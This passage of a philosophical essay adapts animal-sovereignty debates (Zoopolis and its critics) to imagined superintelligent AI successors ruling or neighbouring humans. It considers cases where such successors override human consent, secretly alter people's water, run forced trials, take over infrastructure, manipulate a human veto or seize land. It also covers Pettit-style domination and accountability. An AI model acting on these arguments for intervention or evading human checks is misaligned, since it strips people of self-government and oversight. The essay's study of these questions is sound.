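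The last reply applies the same charge to humans. In a 2015 article that Milburn quotes, Donaldson and Kymlicka say that humans kill billions of animals a year for no better reason than the pleasure of eating them, yet nobody thinks humans lose their sovereignty as a result. They call it "breathtaking hypocrisy" to disqualify orcas for killing out of necessity while excusing humans who kill by choice. *Zoopolis* similarly argues that wild communities mostly live within their environmental means, while human ones do not.

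### Ladwig's answer

Milburn notes that one could accept that human states have failed as well, which he calls "not utterly implausible". He prefers an answer from Bernd Ladwig, who says the charge of hypocrisy confuses humans' moral failures with animals' inability to act morally. Humans who farm animals cruelly can recognise that it is wrong, and their parliaments can ban it, whereas orcas cannot debate how they treat seals.

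Milburn builds on this by distinguishing a state that has failed at something from a failed state. Every existing state has failed animals, but its government could still act differently. A failed state has lost control and has little prospect of regaining it. Wild animal communities never had that kind of control and cannot acquire it. He sets aside the environmental comparison because he thinks protecting citizens from violence is a state's primary responsibility and living sustainably is not.

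The contrast may not be quite as sharp as Ladwig makes it. In *Doing Politics with Animals*, an interview with Donaldson, Meijer explains that Donaldson and Kymlicka's 2025 book draws on research into animal cultures to argue that animals can take part in politics. A herd that changes its route after a bad winter has learned something together. But it has learned about pasture, and Ladwig's point is about learning what one owes to others, where human communities still seem to differ from any herd.

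### Humans under the lenient standard

AI successors might judge human societies as Donaldson and Kymlicka judge wild-animal communities. This comparison and those that follow are inferences from the arguments above.

Human societies would pass easily. They feed most of their people, raise nearly all of their children to adulthood, and have built schools, clinics and courts in most of the places where they live. They would not need the argument from necessity, which could not be used to defend war or slaughterhouses because humans could survive without them. The high bar for intervention and humans' interest in leading their own lives would protect them. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that a police state with curfews might reduce violent crime and still be a poor place to live. The same would be true if a superintelligent administrator locked everyone indoors, though this could probably cut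 road deaths to almost nothing.

Buying vaccines from the successors would not disqualify humans from sovereignty, since Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Scale Political* describes political communities as interdependent and not self-sufficient.

Even under the lenient standard, successors that could stop a genocide by a human state would have a reason to do so, as other human states would. Outsiders may also intervene, and may even have to, when a society uses up its own resources and then claims a neighbour's, which Rawls forbids. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that most human societies do this to wild animals. Successors could therefore curb human expansion without finding humans incompetent to run the places they already have.

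### Humans under the strict standard

To meet the strict standard, a community must be able to protect its members from permanent catastrophe. Successors applying it to humans would probably look at preventable deaths, war, ageing and the farming of animals.

Humans now do far better than any wild species at avoiding preventable deaths, but this is recent. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood. Today fewer than one in twenty die before the age of fifteen, though nearly five million children under five still die each year, many of them from illnesses that doctors know how to prevent or treat. A successor arriving in 1700 would have found a species that had lost half its children for thousands of years with no sign of improvement. Under the strict standard, it might reasonably have declared every human society incompetent, and it would have been wrong about what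 those societies could do. It is hard to tell from outside whether a community can improve, especially before it has started.

War kills a smaller share of humans than predators kill of many wild animal populations. The Second World War, the deadliest in history, killed about 3% of the world's population over six years, while the chimpanzees at Gombe kill at least 15% of the colobus in one year. But governments organise wars deliberately. Donaldson and Kymlicka defend wild communities partly by arguing that these communities are neither deliberately violent nor grossly negligent, which no one could say of humans. An impartial successor might therefore blame humans more than monkeys, even though a smaller share of humans are killed.

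Ageing is a stranger case. It kills everyone who does not die of something else, and although life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, no one is known to have lived past 122. Beings that did not age might see ageing humans as humans see the chimpanzees at Gombe, and wonder why humans put up with ageing. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that most people accept death as a fixed parameter of human life. They think a theory of justice should be for embodied, mortal beings, and that people would need a new one if they ever became "post-human".

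Cormier and Rossi are less willing to accept parameters as fixed. They agree that death is inevitable but think death by predation is not, and they say that our present inability to end predation does not make it a permanent feature of animals' lives. Successors that knew how to stop ageing could make the same argument about humans dying at 85.

Humans could fairly reply that competence depends on whether members can grow and flourish, and that someone who dies at 85 has usually had a chance to do both, unlike a gazelle that dies at three weeks. This reply would be weaker if the successors could offer people 800 healthy years, since dying at 85 might then look like dying in infancy. Even then, the successors could offer the treatment through clinics and let people decide, without taking over human government.

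Farming animals may be the hardest failure to explain for anyone who accepts the rest of *Zoopolis*. The book treats cows, pigs and chickens as fellow citizens, which makes them members of human society. They outnumber its human members, who kill tens of billions of them every year. A society that kills most of its members every year is not very different from Husbandria, except that the marauders there depend on killing and most humans do not. Donaldson's objection that Husbandria involves only one species would not weaken this comparison, because *Zoopolis* counts a society's members without regard to species.

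Strictly applied, though, the standard concerns what a community is able to do. Human governments could close the slaughterhouses, since they have police, laws and other sources of food. They could also stop fighting wars, though with more difficulty. In Milburn's terms, they have failed to protect their members but are not failed communities. Ladwig's point matters so much for humans under the strict standard because it distinguishes a society that won't protect its members from one that can't.

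### How much protection does moral learning give?

Humans' capacity for moral learning is a stronger defence of their competence because they have sometimes used it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888. Women could vote in almost no country in 1890 and can vote in nearly all of them now. In each case much of the pressure came from people inside the society, who persuaded enough of their neighbours.

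The record on animals is worse. Humans kill far more animals now than they did two centuries ago, when British campaigners founded the first society to protect them. A successor could fairly ask how long a society may continue a practice before its ability to stop no longer counts. Cormier and Rossi speak of improvement "in reasonable times", but human reforms have often taken a century. That might seem absurdly long to an AI that reasoned thousands of times faster than people, and it is far longer than a pig's life.

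Moral learning is best at protecting the right to govern oneself in the long run. The Allies occupied Germany in 1945 because of what its government had done, without concluding that Germans were incapable of running a country. West Germany had its own government by 1949, and the occupation formally ended in 1955. The occupiers could plan to leave because the people they governed could come to see what had gone wrong. No one could occupy Rabbit Isle on those terms, because the stoats would go back to eating rabbits as soon as the occupiers left.

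Moral learning would therefore be a weak defence against limited intervention, such as closing slaughterhouses. Humans might one day close them voluntarily, but many animals would die before then.

It also offers little help to people who have lost control of their own institutions. Milburn counts a state as failed when it has lost control and is unlikely to regain it. People who depended on AI systems to run their ministries and power stations might be as capable of moral learning as any earlier society and still meet that description, because they could no longer act on what they learned. AI successors that had taken over those ministries could hardly cite this as proof of human incompetence, since they would have caused the loss of control themselves.

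Successors might believe they could teach humans to behave better by governing them. Some teaching would be possible, and humans might welcome it, as they might welcome the cure for ageing. But people learn much of what they know about justice by making laws and living with the results. If successors made every important decision correctly for them, humans would make fewer mistakes but get much less practice at the ability Ladwig's argument relies on.

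## Could AI successors intervene if they knew how to help?

AI successors might accept that humans were competent to govern themselves and still see people dying of something the successors knew how to prevent. *Zoopolis* lets outsiders intervene in some such cases. It sets rules for humans who want to help wild animals, and successors could apply the same rules to humans. The claims below about what successors may do are inferences from those rules and from their critics' arguments.

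### Three conditions for helping

Cormier and Rossi find three conditions in the book that outsiders must meet before they intervene in a sovereign community:

1. The community has suffered a catastrophe, whether people or nature caused it.
2. The help supports or restores the community's sovereignty and does not undermine it.
3. The community does not reject the help.

If all three hold, outsiders may help and, other things being equal, they have to.

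A vaccine can meet all three. In the interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka imagines a new parasite or bacterium about to devastate an ecosystem. If humans had an effective vaccine, they should use it, because the animals could then go on living as before. Similarly, if a new virus were killing millions of people, successors could deliver a vaccine to human clinics, and the countries they helped would still have their own doctors and governments afterwards.

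Permanent feeding would fail the second condition. Kymlicka argues that if humans guaranteed one wild species its food, its numbers would shoot up, other species would suffer, and humans would have to step in to protect those too. Each intervention would require another, until every species had its own fenced space and food supply.

For humans, the problem would be dependence. If successors gave away grain for thirty years, farmers would leave the land. A single year's supply after a failed harvest would be acceptable, as long as the farmers planted again.

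Mannino doubts that anyone can separate one-off help from systematic help. Kymlicka would let a hiker save a prey animal by making a noise to scare off the predator, and Mannino points out that the same duty presumably applies to each later prey animal. He is right that no number of rescues marks the line. However, the second condition concerns how the help affects the community, not how often it is given. For example, people get flu vaccines every autumn without losing control of their governments.

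Donaldson and Kymlicka think a campaign to end predation would fail on all three counts. In their view, predation isn't a catastrophe, ending it would destroy the animals' sovereignty, and wild animals show by their behaviour that they want to be left alone. Cormier and Rossi reject the first of these claims and doubt the others. They still think humans should stay out of nature for now, so they need a different reason.

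### Five arguments for leaving wild animals alone

They consider five arguments, and reject four of them:

- According to the discretionary argument, helping the victims of misfortune is optional. One version, from the philosopher Tom Regan, is that predators are not moral agents and so violate nobody's rights. Cormier and Rossi object that if helping were optional, nobody would have to help humans in distress either. A boulder is not a moral agent, but someone who could safely pull a stranger out of its path ought to do so.
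- The flourishing argument is that wild animals live well by acting on natures that predation has shaped. Cormier and Rossi reply that this treats natural processes as good in themselves. Predation may benefit a herd, but it's hard to see how it benefits the gazelle that gets eaten.
- The ecocentric argument judges predation by its effect on the ecosystem, which predators often keep healthy. Cormier and Rossi reject it because it would let the good of the ecosystem override individual rights.
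- The consequentialist argument is that predation does more good than harm overall, because it feeds predators and keeps prey from multiplying until they starve. Cormier and Rossi answer that this uses the prey as a means, and that there may be other ways to limit their numbers.

None of these arguments would be much use to humans anyway. The discretionary argument would let successors choose whether to help, so it would not keep them out. An ecocentric successor might well conclude that the planet needed fewer humans.

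The fifth is the fallibility argument, that humans should not intervene because they know too little to avoid doing greater harm. Humans have a duty to help wild animals but also a duty not to make things worse, and ecosystems are so complex that a large intervention probably would. Cormier and Rossi think this argument succeeds. It still allows small acts of help with predictable results, and they say it also gives humans a reason to start testing larger interventions in controlled settings.

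Donaldson and Kymlicka accept the argument that humans know too little to intervene well, but only as a supplementary reason for restraint. Following the philosopher Clare Palmer, they object that it would oblige humans to intervene once they knew enough, and they want a restraint that holds in principle. Cormier and Rossi accept this consequence and call the duty not to intervene "merely contingent". They suspect that animal advocates came to believe in a principle of non-intervention only because nobody has ever been in a position to intervene well.

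### How far would ignorance protect humans?

The fallibility argument would protect humans least from the most capable successors, because outsiders who hold back only out of ignorance have less reason to do so as they learn more. Suppose that a reform of human farming would save a million lives if it worked and kill nine million people if it failed. Counting only lives, it is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 90%. A successor that put the chance at 60% would have to leave the farms alone. If a more capable successor modelled the soil, the weather and the grain markets well enough to be 97% sure, it would have to go ahead, whatever the farmers thought.

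The risk of making things worse would still be a somewhat stronger reason to leave humans alone than to leave frogs alone. Mannino says that if nearly every member of a population dies in pain soon after birth, an outsider would find it hard to make matters worse. Most humans have far more to lose. People also react to attempts to manage them by hoarding, cheating or rebelling, which may make a society harder to predict than a pond ecosystem.

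However, a successor would act on its own estimate of the risk, and people might have no way to check it. Mannino also points out that inaction causes harm, which people tend to overlook. A successor could likewise argue that patients are harmed every year it leaves humans to run their own hospitals.

The duty to learn makes matters worse, because if successors had reason to find out how to intervene safely, they would have reason to run trials, possibly using a town as the controlled setting. This idea has a precedent in *Animal Rights and the Problem of r-Strategists*, a 2017 article by the philosopher Kyle Johannsen. He imagines a human nation in which 400 million of the 500 million infants born in each generation die, from causes such as hunger and exposure. He stipulates that education can't change how people there reproduce and that nobody will volunteer for research. He concludes that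 outsiders would be justified in forcing some citizens to undergo genetic experiments to solve the problem.

Fewer than 4% of children now die before the age of five, a much smaller share than in Johannsen's case. At the present rate, though, about 120 million young children would die over 25 years, so real humans are closer to the case if the number of deaths matters rather than the share. But the case also relies heavily on stipulations that differ from real life. Real parents mostly want their children vaccinated, and real patients volunteer for trials, so successors could prevent most of these deaths without forcing anybody.

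### Would help be wrong if it needed no cages?

Donaldson and Kymlicka think respect for autonomy gives them the principle that the fallibility argument lacks. Much of their case is that ending predation would turn nature into a zoo. In their reply to critics, they accept that humans could make the Belize barrier reef a sanctuary and might help some of the animals there. But to stop the animals eating one another, or falcons eating songbirds, they say humans would have to confine them all separately.

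Zoopolis objects that keeping every wild animal in segregated captivity would be paternalism, meaning interference with someone for that individual's own good. It accepts that some paternalism is justified. We may hold a drunk back from a cliff edge or give a frightened child an injection, because the interference is temporary and leaves them able to run their own lives later, whereas the captivity would never end.

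This is a good objection to caging animals, but some kinds of help don't require it. In *Editing Nature*, Johannsen (2020) proposes research into gene drives, which would change wild animals without confining them. Normally, an animal passes a gene carried on only one of a pair of chromosomes to about half its offspring. In a gene drive, the gene is built to include CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the new gene across. Both chromosomes then carry the gene, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Scientists have spread traits through laboratory insects this way.

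With a gene drive, releasing a few edited animals into the wild could in principle spread a trait through a whole population. Johannsen would most like to turn animals that abandon thousands of young into animals that raise a few, and perhaps turn carnivores into herbivores. If that proved too dangerous, he would consider removing some animals' capacity to suffer. He acknowledges that the plan may be impossible and would need further drives to offset its side effects. But he argues that the harms would come early and affect few animals, mostly those in the laboratory, while the rest would remain free.

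Kymlicka has two relevant replies, but neither quite covers this case. The first, that large interventions always lead to more, is a prediction about ecosystems, so it again relies on what humans cannot yet do. The second is that we should ask whether the trade-off is good for the animals alive now, whatever it does for later generations. That is a strong objection to rounding up wild boar to breed tamer ones, but a gene drive would hardly affect most of the boar alive now.

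Donaldson and Kymlicka also object to radically disrupting animals' ways of life, and this objection applies even if the animals aren't confined. If an intervention led frogs to raise six tadpoles instead of laying a thousand eggs, they could still go where they liked, but they would live very differently from their ancestors. It is hard to say whether this would wrong them, since no frog chose to lay a thousand eggs, and the tadpoles that starve don't benefit from that way of life.

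The human version is easier to judge. Successors might add something harmless to the water supply that made people less aggressive. Murders and wars would stop, and nobody would notice that they had been changed. Most people would still think the successors had done something seriously wrong, because they had changed what everyone wanted without asking anyone. The zoo argument alone gives no reason to object, since nobody would be locked up.

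Johannsen defends editing wild animals without their agreement, but he thinks that humans should be asked. In *Wild Animal Ethics*, the book to which the chapter belongs, he says that a nation planning an intervention should at least seek the permission of others it may affect. He also discusses "daisy-chain" drives, in which each part of the genetic mechanism spreads only the next, so that the drive eventually runs out. Countries that didn't want a drive could then stay out of it.

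### Mistakes, refusals and requests

Donaldson and Kymlicka's remaining reasons apply to humans even if the help would work and confine nobody. One is the freedom to make mistakes. If a successor quietly corrected every bad bill before a parliament voted on it, the laws would improve, but the members would no longer be governing. This reason is weaker when other people suffer for the mistake. A government's freedom to mismanage a harvest is worth little to a child who starves, and at some point the first condition, a catastrophe, applies instead.

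Another objection is that intervening would wrongly make people dependent when they can manage for themselves. Cormier and Rossi answer that dependence is bad only when it reduces someone's capacity for autonomy, and that induced dependence is no worse in itself than natural dependence. Successors could take this as permission to run the power stations, provided that people ended up freer. But if the successors were wrong about that, people could no longer easily take the stations back.

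The best reason to let humans decide whether AI successors intervene is that humans can be asked. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that trust between wild animals and researchers depends on letting the animals tell people to "get lost" and responding when they ask for help. Critics question how much the animals' behaviour shows. Horta points out that we should rescue a trapped animal even if it fights us. Cormier and Rossi add that animals that avoid humans may prefer independence to management, but what matters is whether they would rather be killed by predators than saved, and avoiding humans doesn't show that.

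Neither problem arises with people who understand the offer. Successors could ask them whether they would rather risk dying of malaria or accept a drug from an AI system, and most would probably take the drug. If some refused, successors would know that those people didn't want the help. Greater knowledge weakens the fallibility argument, but it wouldn't weaken this reason for asking, because a more capable successor should find it easier to explain the offer and understand the reply. It could also manipulate the reply more easily, so successors would have to give people time to consult one another and change their minds.

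Successors might answer that, compared with them, every human is like the child who is afraid of the needle. Donaldson and Kymlicka's test for paternalism seems to rule out this argument. The child will grow up and decide about injections for herself, and the drunk will be sober by morning. But no human adult will grow into a successor, so paternalism based on the gap in intelligence would be permanent.

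It is less clear whose refusal should count. Cormier and Rossi argue that it isn't unjust to ignore an aggressor's wish to be left alone. A government that was starving a minority might refuse all aid in the name of national sovereignty, and successors could reasonably ask the minority instead. Most disagreements are less one-sided. If 60% of a country rejected a treatment for ageing and 40% wanted it, successors could treat the people who came forward. But a change to the climate would affect everyone, including those who rejected it, so successors would need some collective decision.

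Respecting a refusal of help is also different from never offering it. The biologist Esvelt asks in *When Are We Obligated To Edit Wild Creatures?* whether humans who gain the power to relieve animal suffering, but decline to use it, are morally responsible for that suffering. The same question would apply to successors that knew how to cure a plague but kept quiet out of respect for human sovereignty. Under the three conditions, they would be obliged to offer the cure.

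### Intervening on behalf of animals

Besides helping humans, AI successors might act against them for the sake of wild animals. *Zoopolis* gives humans much less protection in that case.

The clearest ground for intervention is Rawls's principle that societies may not exhaust their own resources and then claim a neighbour's. Donaldson and Kymlicka think most human societies break this principle at wild animals' expense. Today nobody is strong enough to enforce it against humanity as a whole, but AI successors would be.

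The three conditions give humans little basis for objecting here, because the conditions apply to helping the community that has suffered the catastrophe, which is the animals' community. A logging company's objection would count for no more than an invader's objection to the arrival of an allied army. Humans can't appeal to their own sovereignty either, because it doesn't extend to the forest they are about to clear.

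Successors could therefore stop new roads and mines in wild territory, turn trawlers back from reefs, and limit pollution that crossed into animals' habitats. They might also require people to give back some of the land they had taken. Before intervening themselves, they should probably press human governments to restrain their own citizens, as Hooley would want. They would also have to avoid doing more harm than they prevented. If people in a poor country were clearing forest to grow food, successors would have to offer them another way to eat, because simply blocking them would cause a famine.

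Farmed animals are a different case, because *Zoopolis* counts them as members of human society. Closing slaughterhouses would be more like intervening in a country that was abusing its own citizens. The questions that Donaldson and Kymlicka ask about such interventions give mixed results:

- The killing is deliberate, and most people could live without meat.
- The animals can't say whether they would welcome the help, though it's hard to believe that they would resist being spared.
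- The practice is part of daily life almost everywhere, so an outsider might damage the society in ending it.

The last point should make successors cautious, but it is partly another appeal to ignorance. Successors that could supply cheap meat grown from cells might end the practice without much disruption. When an interviewer asks Kymlicka about feeding such meat to predators, he replies that it would lead to the usual chain of interventions, because somebody would then have to control the numbers and movements of their prey. That reply doesn't protect human meat-eaters from intervention, because people already control the numbers of cows and chickens by breeding them and could breed fewer.

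Successors that helped humans might become partly responsible for what those humans did next. In *Wild Animal Ethics*, Johannsen argues that if humans rescue a predator as compensation for harm they have done, its later kills become harms that humans have caused. He concludes that compensation supports rescuing only herbivores that have few young. By similar reasoning, successors that saved a billion people from a plague would share responsibility for the animals those people went on to eat, and might ask them to stop eating meat in return for the vaccine. The analogy is imperfect because people, unlike lions, can choose what they eat, so most of the responsibility would stay with them. Withholding the vaccine from children because their parents ate meat would also punish the wrong people.

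Successors could also use helping animals as an excuse to take land from humans. If they wanted Ohio, for example, they could claim to be restoring the prairie. One way to check is to see who ends up with the land. If bison and ground squirrels get it, the successors may have been enforcing Rawls's principle, but if the successors fill it with data centres, they have broken the principle themselves.

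## Can sovereignty be secure when only the stronger party can enforce it?

If AI successors filled Ohio with data centres and claimed to have restored the prairie, people could show that the successors had broken their own principle, but could not make them leave. Wild animals are already in this position. The animals on a reef can't sue a trawler's owner or patrol their waters, so their sovereignty lasts only as long as humans restrain themselves and one another.

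### Law and representation

Donaldson and Kymlicka want this restraint to depend on more than goodwill, and say that wild animals' claims "must be legally and politically enforceable". In practice, a legislature would have to write them into law, the institutions representing the animals would have to be able to sue, and a court would need the power to stop a project, such as a mine, that violated the claims.

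Similarly, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with one guardian chosen by the Crown and one by the river's Māori tribes. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't think habitats have rights, but the example shows how a party that cannot speak in court can still be represented there.

In *Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014), Edmundson gives a reason to prefer rights to kindness in such arrangements. He says rights are a fallback when sympathy and affection are weak or absent. If a minister who loves elephants loses an election, the elephants' rights still bind the next minister, even one who doesn't care about elephants.

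But humans fill every role in this system, from writing the law and speaking for the animals to judging the case and sending the police. The doctoral dissertation *Politically Engaged Wild Animals* discusses the political theorist Dinesh Wadiwel's warning that protection through human representatives may turn open domination into a subtler kind of human supremacy. It finds that the warning has some force against wild animal sovereignty.

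The stronger party's members also have to accept the burdens the law places on them. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, notes that women, people without property and indigenous peoples won recognition largely by fighting for it, whereas animals cannot demand membership. He still thinks change is possible, because children and seriously disabled people have also had to rely on others' activism and goodwill, and most people now accept them as full members of society.

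Those examples are less reassuring for humans under AI successors, because every adult was once a child and anyone may become disabled, but no successor would ever have been human. Humans could at least send lawyers to the successors' courts, but they would have no further remedy if the successors ignored the judgment.

### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends the republican theory of freedom, on which being free means not being dominated. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains this with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. On the more familiar view, which *Digital Domination* (2025) traces to Isaiah Berlin, freedom is the absence of restraint, so the horse is free while the reins are slack. Pettit denies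 this because the rider can pull on them at any moment.

In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. More powerful AI successors would seem to meet each part of it:

- They would have the capacity to interfere, since the reversed case supposes that people could not stop them.
- They could do so arbitrarily. By this Pettit means that they could interfere or not as they pleased, and nothing would force them to respect people's interests as those people judged them.
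- They could interfere in choices that people now make for themselves, such as where to build a town or whom to elect.

Interference alone is not domination. A tax office takes people's money, but in a well-run democracy they can challenge the bill in court and vote out the government that set the rate.

In his interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka includes being turned into a client state among the threats that sovereignty is meant to protect against. A client state may run its own schools and courts for decades, but only as long as its patron approves. Humans would be in a similar position if their AI successors stayed out of human territory only because they currently chose to.

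In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He begins with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if humans were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that making AI friendly, which many people worried about this prospect are trying to work out how to do, would not solve the problem, because even kind owners have power over their pets.

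He considers an AI that acts only after asking people what they want, so that humans are the legislature and the AI carries out their decisions. He grants that AI can serve people as a tool in this way. But he argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if the justification fails, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might listen carefully to people, but if they couldn't overthrow it, its power would still depend on its own wishes.

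Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. Humans living with a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, much as dogs try to please the people who feed them. Humans would also find it hard to plan their lives while worrying about how the superintelligence might react.

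Sparrow's conclusion applies to sovereign neighbours as well as pets, because he includes people who merely live alongside a superintelligence. A border would give AI successors a clear rule to follow, but those strong enough to cross it would stay out only if they chose to.

### What if the successors could never want to harm us?

Sparrow thinks humans would be unfree even if the successors were guaranteed never to want to act against human interests, because the successors could still destroy humanity if they wanted to. He says this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

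He thinks humans would be free only if their successors *could* not act against human interests, presumably because they were designed to be unable to want to. He doubts that people could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a being limited in this way would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for humans, and that idea might be wrong.

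The doubt that a successor unable to form certain desires would be an agent seems weak. Luck points out that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Sparrow might reply that a successor would need many more such limits, but it is hard to see why many decent inhibitions would destroy agency if one does not.

The claim that humans would be unfree because the successors could harm them if they wanted to may prove too much. In any town, most of the residents could drive out one family if they all wanted to, and the police could not stop them. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues on similar grounds that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. A republican can answer that neighbours who have not combined are not a single agent with the power to drive the family out.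 If that answer works, humans might be safer among many successors with separate interests than under one, because any successor that invaded Ohio would have to consider how the others would respond. But successors that were copies of the same software might combine much more easily than neighbours do.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about humans' power to override AI systems, quotes Pettit's contrast between people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them and people who are "more or less invulnerable to it". A guarantee that could not fail would seem to put humans closer to the second group.

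It would not give them control. Luck quotes Pettit's later definition of arbitrary interference as interference "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". If the successors promised never to act against human interests, they would still decide what those interests were. They might conclude that Ohioans would be healthier and happier in Oregon, and move them there without breaking the promise. A promise never to enter Ohio without its residents' consent would leave much less to the successors' judgement. Sovereignty has this advantage over a general promise of benevolence because it protects people's territory and decisions whatever the successors think would be good for them.

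People would also need to be able to check the guarantee. Even if it were perfectly reliable, people who could not confirm this would still have reason to flatter the successors and would still fail the eyeball test. Sparrow therefore seems right about a promise of benevolence that only the successors could interpret or inspect, but he is less convincing about a guarantee that required consent and that people had helped to design and could verify. This still leaves the question of how humans could obtain such a guarantee from beings so much more capable than themselves.

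*The Veto Variable* argues that when a power goes unused, it matters "whose work the idleness is", meaning who or what keeps it from being used. The paper is responding to an inference from Harry Frankfurt's example of someone who stands ready to make a person act in a certain way but never needs to, because the person does it anyway. Most philosophers who accept the example think the person is still fully responsible for the act, which might suggest that an unused power makes no difference to freedom either. Suppose that humans have a veto over the successors' projects in Ohio and never use it. If they never use it because they approve of every project, they still have the veto. If the successors have ensured that humans will never use it, for instance by controlling what humans hear about each project, the veto is worthless.

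The paper also notes that a human veto usable at any time and for any reason would be arbitrary power over the AI. If the successors could be wronged by domination, they could use Pettit's argument against humans. Two human states of similar strength can avoid this problem because neither has to have power over the other. Humans and their successors would find it harder to avoid, since anything strong enough to protect humans might give humans power over the successors.

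### Might some domination be acceptable?

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humans but denies that this must be bad. He compares it with a perfectly good God, who would have more power than any AI and whom nobody could overthrow or look in the eye as an equal. He argues that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, however good. Luck thinks that people who would welcome a good God must give up the idea that we should want complete freedom.

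Luck supports this with an imagined future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would not stop them, while one that had this power would prevent the slaughter. Luck thinks the second is plainly better, even though it dominates humans. He suggests that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while someone can still interfere for the right reasons. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

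The example of parents and children shows that complete freedom from interference is not worth every sacrifice, which fits the case for letting successors protect wild animals from humans. It is less clear that the power to interfere has to be unaccountable. Courts and social workers can check parents, and children grow up. In the future Luck describes, nobody can check the superintelligence, so the outcome depends on its being good. Luck does not argue that humans are like children who cannot govern themselves, and he says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

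Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is more pessimistic. Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited authority over humans and argues that it would fail four of six requirements of good government. Rost thinks better institutions could probably fix two of the failures, by limiting the scope of the superintelligence's authority and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two are that citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions and that a permanent gap in ability would leave them dominated. Rost thinks these call for new political theory.

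Adding more safeguards might not help, and one of Rost's observations explains why. In a human state, a court may catch what the auditors missed, and a journalist may catch what both missed. Under a superintelligence, these checks would weaken together, because each relies on humans' ability to understand and oversee what the superintelligence does.

Sovereignty would ease the problem of reasons more than the problem of domination. People living under their own laws would only need to understand what the successors did at the border, such as how much heat their reactors released. They would still depend on the successors' decision to leave them alone. Rost treats this as a gap in political theory, but Pettit's theory implies that humans would be dominated if the successors were permanently more powerful.

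### Would a protectorate be a better description?

Hooley proposes a Wild Animal Protectorate as an alternative to sovereignty, openly acknowledging that wild animals depend on humans. A protected state usually runs its own internal affairs while a stronger state defends it. Hooley thinks this model handles borders, political representation and international protection better than sovereignty does.

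Applied to humans, the model has the advantage of making a named protector responsible for keeping other successors out, so people would know whom to blame if it failed. Rost describes a theory that suits this arrangement. The legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent holds that a state has authority because it is obliged to act for its people, as a trustee is. On this view, people need not have chosen the trustee, but the arrangement must remain revocable. This condition is a problem for humans, because a trustee they could not dismiss might in effect be their master, even if it treated them well.

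The model fits humans less well in other respects. A protected state often gives up its foreign policy. Caribou lose nothing by this because they don't conduct diplomacy, but humans can negotiate for themselves and would lose a great deal. The right to leave might matter in the same way. *Castelló (2022) on Aussie Wild Animals* (2023) describes a proposal that gives Australian animals territory, political representation and internal self-determination, but no right to secede. Kangaroos are unlikely to want to secede, but a human community might, and it would then matter whether the AIs had to consider its demand.

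Human protectorates have had mixed results. In 1904 Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and territory, but it made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. Britain declared a protectorate over Bechuanaland, in southern Africa, in 1885. Ten years later it planned to hand the territory to Cecil Rhodes's company, but three Tswana chiefs travelled to Britain and campaigned against the plan with help from churches and newspapers. They lost only a strip of land for a railway, and the country became independent as Botswana in 1966. It may have helped that the land seemed worth little, since geologists did not find its large diamond deposits until 1967.

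"Protectorate" would describe the balance of power between humans and AI successors more accurately than "sovereignty", but "sovereignty" would better describe what the successors owed humans, because it implies that the territory was never the successors' to give. Hooley's model may therefore be most useful for explaining how successors should carry out their duties to a sovereign people, rather than as a replacement for sovereignty.

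### How guaranteed territories have fared

Stronger parties have often promised territory to weaker ones. In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. By 1830 Georgia had extended its own laws over Cherokee land, where prospectors had found gold. The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia, but in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall held that they could not sue as a foreign state. He reasoned that the tribes were "domestic dependent nations" whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian.

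A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court did rule that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia had imprisoned a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living there without a state licence. Georgia ignored the ruling on Cherokee territory, and President Andrew Jackson did not try to enforce it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land. The Cherokee government rejected it, but the Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing some 16,000 people west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

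In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could override Indian treaties and that judges must presume it had acted in good faith. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche said that no surrender of their shared land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1900 Congress approved a deal that, according to the tribes, lacked enough valid signatures, and opened about two million acres to settlers. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued and lost. Under a wider policy of dividing up reservations, tribal land in the United States fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

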